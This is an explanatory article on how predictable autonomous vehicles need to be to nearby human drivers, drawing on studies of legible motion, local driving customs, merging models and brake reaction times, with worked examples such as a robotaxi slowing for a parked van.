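# How predictable autonomous vehicles must be to human drivers, and the risks of driving too cautiously or ignoring local customs

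## What does it mean for an autonomous vehicle to be predictable?

An autonomous vehicle is predictable to the extent that its next movements match what nearby drivers expect. Its computer does all the driving, so nobody on board has to supervise or take over. The best-known examples are robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports a total of more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Robotaxis drive in mixed traffic, meaning they share the road with human drivers, who have to guess, often within a second or two, what the driverless car will do next.

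Suppose an autonomous vehicle on a main road slows from 50 to 30 km/h shortly before a junction where it has priority, because a parked van is blocking its view of the pavement. It will speed up again as soon as the view clears. A driver waiting in the side road takes the slowing as an offer to go first. An oncoming driver who wants to turn across the vehicle's path thinks the offer is for her. The driver behind assumes the vehicle is about to turn off, and starts to pull out around it. All three guesses are reasonable but wrong, although the vehicle has broken no traffic rule.

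### From sensors to movement

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for an autonomous vehicle as a chain of four modules. Perception uses sensor data to identify the objects around the vehicle and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning selects the vehicle's path and speed, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. At the junction, perception detects the van and the waiting car, prediction allows for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, and planning sets the speed at 30 km/h.

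Many newer systems no longer run perception, prediction and planning as separate programs. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), separate programs can work poorly together because engineers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that matter little for planning, or build a prediction module whose forecasts the planner cannot use. End-to-end systems train the parts together, with the final driving as the target. The survey also notes that people now use "end-to-end" too broadly, and that these systems still have internal structure. For example, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own path, and a separate layer that checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the vehicle follows it. Perception,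 prediction and planning are therefore still good names for the jobs, however the software is organized.

The driving policy is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's actions based on what it perceives and predicts. Engineers can make it more or less cautious in several places.

How cautiously an autonomous vehicle drives depends partly on the range of actions by other drivers that it plans for. Planning for nearly everything another driver could do leaves much less road to use than planning only for what that driver will probably do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that learns this range as it drives. The planner kept a larger margin when overtaking a car that cut in erratically than when overtaking one that drove steadily.

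Another is the amount of risk the planner accepts. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) sets the maximum with a single number. Raising it makes the driving style more aggressive, and lowering it makes the style more conservative but loses time.

A car's behavior also depends on its training. Waymo trains its driving model partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions, so a heavy penalty for close passes and a light one for delay would presumably produce a hesitant car. But in a radio interview carried by WUKY (2025), a reporter said Waymo had deliberately made its cars "more confidently assertive", on the grounds that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

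With different settings, the vehicle at the junction might have passed the van at 45 km/h or at 15 km/h. None of the settings described here accounts for how the driver behind will interpret what the vehicle does. Designers have to account for that separately, and to do so they need to know which property they want the vehicle to have.

### Predictable movement and legible movement

The most useful distinction, which comes from work on robot arms rather than cars, is between movement that reveals its purpose and movement that looks expected. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that these are different properties that often conflict, whereas roboticists had often treated the first as a by-product of the second. They separated the two by the direction in which the observer reasons.

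An observer who already knows what a robot is trying to do expects it to take a certain path, usually the most efficient one, such as the shortest. The closer the robot keeps to that path, the more predictable its movement is.

For legibility, the observer reasons from movement to goal. She sees only the first part of the path and has to work out where it leads. Legibility is how quickly she can do so. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the measure as a weighted average over the whole movement:

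legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing the path up to time t, and the weight f(t) is larger for early moments than for late ones. A movement that makes her 90% sure of the goal in the first second scores higher than one that leaves her unsure until the end.

A robot reaching for one of two bottles that stand side by side shows how the properties differ. An observer who knows that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle expects its hand to go straight there. But the same motion does not show someone without that knowledge which bottle the robot is reaching for. If the hand first swings too far to the right, its path is longer and odder, but the target is clear.

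*Legible Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Brüdigam, Ahmic and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to a lane change. In its simulation of a two-lane motorway, a slow car drives in the right lane at 100 km/h, and the autonomous vehicle follows 47 metres behind it at 105 km/h. A third car approaches in the left lane, another 47 metres back, at 110 km/h. Suppose the autonomous vehicle plans to let the third car pass before pulling out to overtake. Anyone who knew the plan would expect it to stay in the middle of its lane for now and follow the slow car at a steady distance. This movement is predictable, but it is close to useless to the third car's driver, because a vehicle about to pull out looks much the same. Turn signals do not help here, because there is none for "staying put" and, as Brüdigam and colleagues remark, drivers who signal a lane change often do so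 only as they make it.

In the simulation, the third car could not predict what the autonomous vehicle would do, so it slowed down and no car overtook another. The researchers then added a term to the planner that favours movements from which others can infer the plan, and left the safety limits unchanged. When the autonomous vehicle planned to let the third car overtake first, it drifted towards the right edge of its lane and dropped back from the slow car. The third car's estimated probability that the autonomous vehicle would stay in its lane rose past a threshold of 85%, and the third car accelerated past both vehicles. When the autonomous vehicle planned to overtake first, it drifted left and the third car made room.

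This demonstrates the logic but gives little evidence about how people drive. The third car was a few lines of code, and it computed its estimate with the same formula whose value the planner was designed to increase. A human driving at 110 km/h in a clear left lane might well have driven straight on.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested how far a robot can exaggerate its movements before they confuse people. They had the robot depart from the expected path by different amounts and asked novice users what it was doing. Larger departures made the goal clearer up to a point, beyond which users found the movement confusing and their confidence fell. A car that drifts slightly towards the lane marking may likewise give the driver behind useful information, but a lurch would probably look like a malfunction.

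Human drivers reveal their plans through the way they move. *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (2023) found that in recorded left turns across oncoming traffic, drivers who meant to go first began to steer and shift sideways before they reached the junction. Those who meant to yield drove straight into the junction before turning. Showing intent through speed, position and timing, without lights, horn or gestures, is called implicit communication. It can also go wrong. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who use driver-assistance systems that they must still supervise, said of complex intersections that "it would look like it was committing to the wrong road".

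At the junction with the parked van, the car's slowing was predictable in the robot-arm sense, because anyone who knew about the blocked view would have expected it. But it was hardly legible, because yielding, turning off and edging forward to see past a van all begin with the same drop in speed.

A driver in the next lane isn't told the vehicle's goal, so she has to infer it before she can predict what the vehicle will do. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to extend a car-industry safety standard to driverless vehicles, therefore uses "predictability" in a wider sense that includes legibility. It defines predictability as the extent to which other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour "before they must commit to their own response". The deadline is the important addition, because a plan that becomes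 obvious only after a driver has pulled out of a side road is no use to her. The definition at the start of this section follows the wider sense because that is the one that matters for traffic, though it leaves open how to measure predictability.

### Consistency, and driving like a human

An autonomous vehicle is consistent if it does the same thing each time it meets the same situation. Consistency may make the vehicle predictable to drivers who have met it often enough, but it doesn't help a driver meeting it for the first time. Even if the vehicle has slowed for every parked van in the city, a driver who has never met it before will still be puzzled when it slows for the next one.

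Consistency also doesn't last by itself, because a company can change the behaviour of every car it runs with one software update, whereas the drivers of an ordinary make of car don't all change how they drive at once. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the behaviour of Waymo's cars in San Francisco had changed over a matter of weeks or months. For example, they had begun to roll forward at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, instead of waiting for the road to be empty. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, and Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* noted that the remedy was again a software update. Both changes may well be improvements, but people who had learned what to expect from these cars had to learn some of it again.

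Being predictable is also different from driving like a human, though the literature disagrees on this. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* (2025) takes the common view that autonomous vehicles are easier for others to predict and understand when they behave as people do. Shinde and colleagues state that their definition does not require a vehicle to imitate average human drivers, and they warn that recordings of human driving may contain unsafe habits. The common view must be partly right, because drivers get most of their expectations from other human drivers. But human resemblance fails as a definition of predictability, because plenty of people change lanes without signalling, and a computer that copied them would be hard to predict.

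Similarity to human movement and legibility require different measurements, which *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) lists separately. A researcher can measure similarity by computing the average distance between the vehicle's path and a path that a person drove. To measure legibility, the researcher has to ask people what they think the vehicle will do next, how sure they are, and afterwards whether it surprised them. A vehicle can closely match a person's path and still be hard to predict, because that person may not have made their intentions clear either.

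### Law, custom and caution

Some of what drivers expect comes from traffic law, but much of it comes from custom, the unwritten rules that drivers in a place follow and expect others to follow, whether or not they match the law. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, give two reasons why knowing the law is not enough to understand traffic. First, the law leaves much open. In a jam, a driver who wants to change lanes is forbidden from hitting anyone, but the law does not specify who should make room for whom, so drivers rely on custom. Second, people break the law in ways that others expect. For example, an experienced driver may cross a solid white line to pass on the right of a car waiting to turn left.

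Sometimes two legal duties conflict, and drivers follow custom in choosing between them. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers should not cross the double line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. Human drivers go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles have to understand customs to make sense of the people who follow them, though they add that they are not asking the vehicles to break traffic rules.

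Norm-blind driving means applying written rules and fixed margins regardless of local driving customs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that always waits three seconds at stop signs, which they treat as the legal norm, while other drivers wonder why it does not move.

Conservative driving means keeping larger margins, yielding more often or braking sooner than most human drivers would in the same situation. The same following distance can therefore be conservative in one city and ordinary in another. One driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* called the "Chill" setting of a driver-assistance system "way too conservative" because it stopped completely for a speed bump.

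Conservative driving and norm-blindness can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them because a vehicle that sits at an empty stop line shows both. Letting other cars merge onto the motorway is customary in Germany, according to Scarì and colleagues, though less so in some other countries. An autonomous vehicle on a German motorway could keep a very long distance to the car ahead and still open a gap for each car that joins, which would be conservative but respect the custom. Another could follow closely, hold its speed and close the gap because the law gives it priority over joining traffic. That vehicle would be norm-blind without being timid, and a driver running out of slip road could reasonably have expected it to make room.

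The vehicle that slowed for the parked van was conservative if most drivers there would have kept their speed. It was also norm-blind if drivers in that town slow down to let others out of side roads and its driving policy takes no account of this. Drivers waiting in side roads will then keep mistaking its slowing for a signal to pull out.

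## How do drivers work out what another vehicle will do next?

Drivers predict what another vehicle will do mostly from how it moves, and they judge that movement against what the road and the traffic rules lead them to expect. The driver waiting in the side road near the parked van can see how far away the autonomous vehicle is and which way it is pointing. She can also see that it is slowing down with its indicators off, but she can't see its plan. She knows that it has priority, and that cars with priority don't usually slow down without a reason.

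Researchers broadly agree that drivers use another vehicle's movement to predict what it will do next, but they disagree about how. Drivers may simply extend the vehicle's recent movement into the future, or they may try to work out what its driver wants.

### Movement as a signal

Road users seldom use a horn, a flash of the headlights or a wave to tell each other what they are about to do. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, had observers record 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where no traffic light controlled who went first. At all six sites, drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and neither drivers nor pedestrians made many hand gestures. Some of the pedestrians then filled in a questionnaire, and their answers showed that they relied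 more on what the vehicle did than on signals from its driver.

These numbers are for pedestrians, so they don't carry over directly to two drivers. Drivers probably have even less chance to gesture, since both are moving and behind glass. In *Expecting the unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on how drivers interact at intersections, Houtenbos (2008) finds it remarkable that so few accidents happen when road users, particularly those in cars, can communicate so little. The obvious exception is the indicator, an explicit signal that drivers use all the time. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* points out that eye contact and similar signals become highly relevant at short distances and low speeds, where they help clear up misunderstandings. An autonomous vehicle with an empty driver's seat can't make eye contact, so it has one fewer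 way to do this.

Most of the time, drivers have to judge what another vehicle will do from how it moves. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017) observed urban intersections and argued in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* that drivers and pedestrians coordinate mainly through movement in context. They also noticed that drivers sometimes move the car purely to communicate. What a movement means depends on the shape of the road, the traffic at that moment and the local culture. A driver who creeps forward at a junction where several cars have stopped and are waiting for one another is probably claiming the next turn to go, but if a hedge blocks her view, she may only be trying to see round it.

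People usually take early slowing as a sign that a driver is yielding, but they are sometimes wrong. *Human predictions of another vehicle at an intersection* (Sluimer, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a simulator experiment in which Tian and colleagues (2023) varied how a car braked as it approached a pedestrian. More people crossed when the car braked early, but people also took a low, constant speed as a sign of yielding, which led to more dangerous crossings. Others can also reasonably conclude that a driver is yielding when she stops several metres before she needs to, because she has given up road she could have used.

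Sideways movement may be easier to read than changes in speed. Sluimer also reports work by Miller and colleagues (2022), in which drivers meeting at a narrow passage from opposite ends interpreted a shift towards the edge or the centre of the road faster than braking, stopping or holding speed. According to work cited in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), drivers also show their intent through the gaps they leave (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) and through speed and acceleration (Kauffmann and colleagues, 2018, who studied lane changes). On a motorway, for instance, a driver who eases off and lets the gap ahead grow is often inviting the car in the next lane to move over.

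Drivers use the pedals both to control the car and to signal to other people, and nobody outside can tell which purpose a given touch of the brake served. The people around the vehicle at the parked van therefore had no reason to rule out a signal.

### Guessing which way a car will turn

Sluimer's own experiment measured how much each cue contributes when a driver predicts another car's direction. Thirty people took part, but Sluimer excluded the data from one who had tested a pilot version. They watched 168 simulated scenes from the driver's seat of a car approaching a four-way intersection at 5 m/s (18 km/h). Another car approached at 10 m/s and got there first. After about five seconds, the picture froze and the cars disappeared. Participants then moved a dot inside a triangle whose corners stood for left, right and straight on, so they could give answers such as "90% left, 10% straight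 on".

The scenes varied five things about the other car:

- its position, which was ahead of the participant, opposite, or coming from the left or right
- its heading just before the freeze, from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right
- its indicators, on or off, and never misleading
- its speed, which stayed constant or fell through early gentle braking or late hard braking
- its place in the lane, 20 centimetres to the left or right of the middle.

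The other car's heading and position had the largest effects. When it pointed straight ahead, participants were on average about as certain as if they had given one direction a 75% chance. This rose to about 90% when the car pointed 10 degrees to the left. When the car came from the left or the right, participants mostly predicted that it would go straight on, but they were much less sure and took about half a second longer to answer than when they were following it.

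People predicted "straight on" more often when the car held its speed and a turn more often when it braked. How hard it braked made no difference. The thesis's abstract lists deceleration among the cues that affected people's confidence in their predictions, but the results show no significant effect. The driver behind the vehicle at the parked van also guessed that it would turn.

Indicators changed both the direction participants predicted and their confidence, though less than Sluimer had expected. I would not read much into the small effect, because it was strong when participants followed the other car and weaker when they saw it from elsewhere, and the screen's limited resolution made the lamps hard to see. Hamilton and colleagues (2014), whose study Sluimer summarises, used videos of real traffic and found indicators to be the most important cue. Their observers predicted turns with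 about 90% accuracy when the car was within 20 metres of the intersection but only about 70% at 30 to 50 metres, so early predictions are often wrong even with human drivers.

The 20-centimetre offset had no measurable effect, so a slight drift within the lane, like the one in Brüdigam and colleagues' simulated lane change, may not tell other drivers much. But the cars in Sluimer's scenes kept the same offset throughout, whereas a drift is a change that people might notice. Some participants guessed aloud while the scene was still running, and Sluimer observed that the car's position in the lane influenced these early guesses, though participants ignored it once the car began to turn.

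The thesis measures what people predict but can't show whether they were right, because the scenes had no ending. Participants also had nothing else to watch, which is rare at a real intersection. Their doubts about cars from the side have at least two possible causes. Part of the participant's own car blocked some of the view to the left. And in Germany and the Netherlands, where Sluimer ran the experiment, a car from the left must normally give way at an unmarked intersection, so one that didn't slow down contradicted what participants had learned to expect. Either way, a driver on a side road also sees main-road traffic from the side, the same unhelpful angle.

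### A model of two drivers merging

Sluimer's participants predicted what a car would do when it could not react to them. On the road, the other driver is making predictions too, and each driver's response changes what the other sees. Siebinga and colleagues built a computer model of this for two cars whose lanes merge into one. Neither driver can steer, so they only have to settle who goes first.

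Each driver begins with a plan. She picks a constant acceleration for the next six seconds that keeps her close to her preferred speed without much use of either pedal. Mathematically, she minimises

J = Σ [(v_t − v_d)² + a_t²]

where v_t is her speed at time t, v_d is the speed she prefers and a_t is her acceleration. The formula contains nothing about the other car, so on an empty road she would simply hold her speed.

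The next part of the model is communication, which is limited to her observing the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with no indicators or gestures. She sees position and acceleration perfectly but misjudges speed by a small amount that varies over time. Siebinga and colleagues added this error because real people in identical situations sometimes braked and sometimes accelerated, as they might if they had misjudged the other car's speed.

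She uses these observations to form a belief about where the other car is going. She takes its average acceleration over the last four seconds and expects this to continue, with some uncertainty:

μ_a = mean of the accelerations observed over the last 4 s

σ_a² = (a_c / 3)² + variance of those accelerations

Here μ_a is the acceleration she expects and σ_a is its standard deviation, which measures how much the actual value might differ from it. a_c is the largest acceleration that drivers find comfortable, which the researchers set at 1 m/s² based on earlier studies. They divide it by three because 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean, so a car with a steady record should almost always stay within comfortable limits. The variance term makes her less certain when the car has recently been inconsistent.

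She uses the expected acceleration to work out a range of likely positions for every quarter of a second over the next six seconds. The researchers centre two bell curves on the same expected position, a narrower one for ordinary driving and a wider one that allows for surprises such as emergency braking.

She then compares this belief with her own plan. Her perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will occupy the same stretch of road. As long as this risk stays below her personal upper limit, she keeps to her plan. When it goes above the limit, she re-plans by looking for a new constant acceleration that brings the risk well down again. Once the risk has stayed below a second, lower limit for 1.6 seconds, she treats the conflict as over and returns to her preferred speed.

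Drivers' risk limits differ from person to person and shift with the relative position and speed of the two cars. Siebinga and colleagues included this shift to reflect traffic rules and customs, for example that the driver behind usually has to prevent a collision. In an earlier paper on the general framework, *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, changing only a simulated driver's risk limits made the driver more aggressive or more conservative.

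Each time a driver re-plans, her car's acceleration changes, and the other driver uses that change to update her own belief. This feedback can lead to misunderstandings. In two of ten simulated trials of one condition, the left driver accelerated, then changed her mind and braked. By then the right driver had already begun to brake in response to the acceleration. With both cars braking, the left driver had to come to a complete stop. The human participants had similar misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a collision or a smaller change of speed, never in a standstill.

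### What hesitation does to the other driver's prediction

The belief equations can be used to calculate how much a car's hesitation adds to an observer's uncertainty. If a car has held a constant speed for four seconds, the variance of its acceleration is zero and σ_a is 1/3, or about 0.33 m/s². If it has instead spent half of that time accelerating at 1 m/s² and half braking at 1 m/s², its average acceleration is still zero, but the variance is 1 and σ_a is √(0.11 + 1), or about 1.05 m/s². The observer has the same best guess about both cars, but she is about three times as uncertain about where the hesitant one will be.

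Over three seconds, ordinary mechanics turns these figures into a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres for the steady car and 4.7 metres for the hesitant one, which is slightly more than the length of the simulated cars. (The formula for position in the paper grows more slowly with time, but the ratio between the two cars stays the same.)

The same calculation works for other patterns of movement:

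| The other car's last four seconds | Expected acceleration (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0 | 0.33 |
| Constant braking at 1 m/s² | −1 | 0.33 |
| Three seconds braking, then one second accelerating, both at 1 m/s² | −0.5 | 0.93 |
| Equal time braking and accelerating at 1 m/s² | 0 | 1.05 |

The second row matters for cautious vehicles. A car that brakes evenly is as easy to predict as one that holds its speed, so on this account driving slowly doesn't make a car less predictable, but changing what it is doing does.

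The table also roughly describes the parked-van junction. Braking from 50 to 30 km/h at 1 m/s² takes between five and six seconds. By the end, the driver in the side road has seen four full seconds of even braking and confidently expects more. Then the view clears and the autonomous vehicle speeds up. One second later she still expects it to slow down, but is far less certain. After another second her best guess is that it will hold its speed, although it is accelerating towards her. If she pulled out while she was confident that it would keep braking, her prediction was reasonable.

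Uncertainty about another car's position can raise or lower the risk a driver perceives. If the other car would otherwise seem certain to miss the driver's, uncertainty makes a collision look more likely. If a collision would otherwise seem certain, uncertainty makes it look less likely, because some of the possible positions are harmless. A hesitant car could therefore make one driver brake unnecessarily and leave another too relaxed.

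### How well the model matches people

Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with an experiment in which nine pairs of volunteers drove towards a merge point in linked simulators. Each participant saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the pedals. A curtain and noise-cancelling headphones meant they could communicate only through their cars' movements. The cars travelled at about 10 m/s and would have collided if neither driver had acted. Participants had to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash, and they had to wait 20 seconds if they crashed. Each pair drove eleven starting situations ten times, for a total of 990 trials.

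People crashed in 28 trials, and the simulated drivers crashed in 29 of their 990. The remaining comparisons exclude crashes. People merged with an average gap of 4.5 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in the model. The model also reproduced differences within pairs, such as the pair in which the left driver did nearly all the adjusting. Like people using the pedals, the simulated drivers held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another. These switches may help the other driver, since each one makes a decision visible.

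It did less well with differences in speed. Their effect on how strongly the simulated drivers accelerated or braked was the opposite of their effect on people, and the researchers don't fully know why.

The close match in crashes is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned several settings by hand to fit the human data and estimated each person's risk limits from the same trials. But they based those limits only on what each participant did in the first second after gaining control, so the rest of each trial, including the gaps and who went first, was a real test.

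The experiment was also much simpler than driving on a motorway. The volunteers saw the road from above, so they had no blind spots and needed no mirrors. They did not steer, and neither driver had the right of way. They were 25 years old on average, and each drove all 110 trials with the same partner, so the pairs had plenty of time to get used to each other. In the doctoral thesis that contains this work, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) found that who merged first depended mostly on the cars' starting positions and speeds and little on who was driving. I suspect that a priority rule or an unfamiliar partner would have changed this.

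The four-second memory needs particular caution because nobody measured it. The researchers chose it to suit the scenario and keep the computation fast. They report that changing such settings has little effect on the model's behaviour, but it does affect the parked-van calculation. With a two-second memory, the driver in the side road would have understood the acceleration fully after two seconds instead of four. Uncertainty about a car that keeps switching between braking and accelerating would still increase threefold with a shorter memory, as long as the memory covered equal amounts of both.

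Another limit, which matters more at intersections, is that the model driver's belief centres on a single most likely future, with positions on either side becoming less and less likely. Sluimer's participants could split their answer between left and right, which is often reasonable at a junction. A car that slows on the main road might stop to let someone out or continue past, and a belief centred halfway between the two would predict something the car is unlikely to do. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic situations will require beliefs that cover several manoeuvres.

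### Motives and expectations

The driver in this model doesn't consider why the other car is moving as it is. If it speeds up, she expects it to be further along, whether its driver is impatient or hasn't noticed her. Other researchers think that people predict behaviour by attributing goals and motives to others, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Siebinga and colleagues themselves cite work by Markkula and colleagues (2023) on encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, in which a model where everyone just maximised a short-term payoff could not explain what people did. The researchers needed several further mechanisms, including theory of mind and implicit communication.

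Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, tested the two ideas against each other. Participants stood at the edge of a virtual road and judged whether an approaching vehicle was stopping. Tzigieras then tried to reproduce their average judgements with three models. The first, based on visible deceleration, did fairly well overall but failed when the vehicle kept a constant speed, because people's judgements then still depended on how fast it was going and how soon it would arrive. The second, which assumed that the driver would do whatever was most beneficial, captured most of these effects but did less well when the vehicle had almost stopped. The third combined the two and matched the average judgements almost perfectly, both in this experiment and in a second one with new speeds and manoeuvres.

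Tzigieras proposes that people rely on expectations while a vehicle is far away and pay more attention to its braking as it gets closer. This is the best evidence here that observers use more than a vehicle's recent movement. But it comes from pedestrians, and drivers, who are also moving and have other traffic to watch, may have less time to think about anyone's motives.

Drivers form some expectations before they see the other car do anything. Houtenbos treats expectancy, or what a driver expects others to do in a given situation, as a key concept for explaining how drivers interact. Houtenbos also notes that road layout and formal rules help to organise an encounter before anyone signals. For example, a driver on a priority road expects a car in a side road to wait, and feels sure of this after seeing very little of the car.

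Traffic rules don't always tell drivers who will go first. In Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, three cars can arrive together at an unmarked T-junction and each have to yield to one of the others. This happens when the car from the left wants to go straight on and the other two want to turn left. One driver then has to start moving, and the others have to work out what she intends to do.

Siebinga and colleagues' model includes rules and customs only in the driver's decision to act. A rule can make her more willing to brake, but it doesn't change where she expects the other car to go. A rule surely affects both a real driver's willingness to brake and her expectations, as the doubts of Sluimer's participants about cars from the left suggest.

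If drivers predicted a vehicle's next move only from its recent movement, an autonomous vehicle that braked early and evenly on a clear main road would be as predictable as a car can be. If they also look for a reason behind the movement, the same braking is puzzling, and each person nearby will assume the reason that makes most sense from where they are. That would explain the three wrong guesses at the parked van. Smoother braking would not have corrected any of them, because none of the drivers knew that the van was blocking the vehicle's view.

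## How much predictability does a nearby driver need?

A nearby driver needs an autonomous vehicle to be predictable enough that she can correct a wrong guess before it leads to a crash. How predictable it must be depends mostly on how much time she has. The driver behind the vehicle at the parked van wrongly thinks it is about to turn off, but it is slowing gently, at about 1 m/s². Even if she is following 1.2 seconds behind and doesn't react, she would take nearly six seconds to reach its bumper. If it braked hard for a pedestrian instead, she would have to start braking within little more than one second.

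The driver in the side road has to notice her mistake before she pulls out.

### How quickly drivers brake

The best-known figures come from a review by Green (2000), which Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, summarise and then criticise. Green concluded that reaction time depends mainly on what the driver expects:

- 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when she knows that she will have to brake
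- 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car ahead
- 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering her path.

At 50 km/h, a car covers about ten metres in the 0.75 seconds between the fastest and slowest of these.

Some reaction times measured in real traffic are longer. Green's website, Visual Expert, cites a study by Wood and Zhang (2021) that compared drivers who crashed with drivers who narrowly avoided a crash. The mean reaction times of the two groups were 1.60 and 2.03 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.5 seconds. With this much variation, many drivers are far slower than the mean, so it is a poor guide to what a vehicle has to allow for.

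### Two cars at 50 km/h

Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, which is 16.7 metres, and both brake at 6 m/s². Each car needs about 16 metres to stop once its brakes are on. The distance between them therefore shrinks only by what the follower covers before she starts to brake:

distance left = speed × (time gap − reaction time)

If her reaction time is longer than the time gap, the result is negative and she hits the car ahead. Her speed at impact is √(2 × braking × missing distance). With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she needs another 4.2 metres to stop, so she hits the stopped car at 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

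The table compares this with a lead car that brakes half as hard. The follower brakes at 6 m/s² in both cases.

| Follower's reaction time | Lead car brakes at 6 m/s² | Lead car brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | stops 6 m short | comes no closer than 15 m |
| 1.25 s | hits at about 10 km/h | comes no closer than 12 m |
| 1.5 s | hits at about 25 km/h | comes no closer than 10 m |
| 2.0 s | hits at about 42 km/h | comes no closer than 5 m |

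If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², it takes 32 metres to stop, which gives the driver behind 16 more metres of road. Her longest safe reaction time rises from 1.2 to about 2.4 seconds.

A car needs more room to brake more gently, so it usually has to start earlier. If the lead car has to stop at a particular line, braking one second sooner lets it brake at 3.2 m/s² instead of 6 and gives the follower exactly one more second to react. Conservative vehicles brake sooner than most drivers would, which makes them easier to follow in this respect. They become harder to follow when they brake for things other drivers would ignore, because the driver behind has no reason to be ready.

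Flashing lights can also reduce this time. *Incandescent Bulb and LED Brake Lights* (2020) cites tests in which flashing brake and hazard lights shortened drivers' braking responses by 0.14 to 0.62 seconds. In the two-car example, a driver who would normally respond in 1.5 seconds needs to respond 0.3 seconds sooner to avoid contact.

The law usually expects the following driver to keep enough distance. In Denver in August 2026, a driver rear-ended a Waymo car that, according to Waymo, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely, as Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. But a driver can be at fault and still have had too little warning, and many people follow the car ahead by 1.2 seconds or less.

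### Why there is no single reaction time

The table presents reaction time as a fixed property of the driver. Summala (2000) objected to this soon after Green's review appeared, citing evidence that drivers can respond to highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough.

Markkula and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, mostly from the United States. They measured urgency by looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image in the driver's eye as the gap closes. Dividing the image's growth rate by its size gives roughly one divided by the time left before a collision at current speeds. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after this value reached a threshold, and sooner when the situation was more urgent.

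Experiments also show that drivers react faster when they are closer to a braking vehicle ahead. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, describes an analysis of many studies in which a lead vehicle braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap when the lead vehicle began to brake explained 88% of the differences between studies.

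Expectation may still matter, because the 88% describes differences between the averages of whole studies, which all used the same kind of event, and doesn't measure how much individual drivers differ. Expectation is central to Engström and colleagues' own account. A driver approaching a red light behind another car expects its brake lights to come on and may already be slowing down, so it makes little sense to time her response from the moment they do. On a clear road, the same brake lights contradict what she believes. In their model, surprising evidence gradually changes her belief, and she responds when the new belief is strong enough. She needs enough evidence to avoid often braking for nothing, but waiting for too much would make her brake too late.

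Much of the disagreement over reaction times arises because researchers measure them from different starting points. In the two-car example, suppose the following driver ignores brake lights and notices a problem only when the looming value reaches an illustrative threshold of 0.2 per second. If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², this takes 0.53 seconds. If she needs another 0.8 seconds to respond, her reaction time is 0.8 seconds measured from the threshold but 1.33 seconds from the start of braking.

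The same calculation shows that the table makes gentle braking look better than it is, because the driver behind takes longer to notice it. At 3 m/s², the looming value takes 1.01 seconds to reach 0.2, so she starts to brake at 1.81 seconds. Gentle braking is still much safer, because she comes no closer than about 7 metres, whereas she hits the hard-braking car at about 17 km/h.

### What happens before the brake pedal moves

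Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) break the delay down further with a computer model of a driver in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, a joint project of Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The simulated driver keeps predicting how the situation will develop and prefers futures in which it makes progress and doesn't crash. When the predictions turn bad, surprise builds up, and once it passes a threshold the driver makes a new plan.

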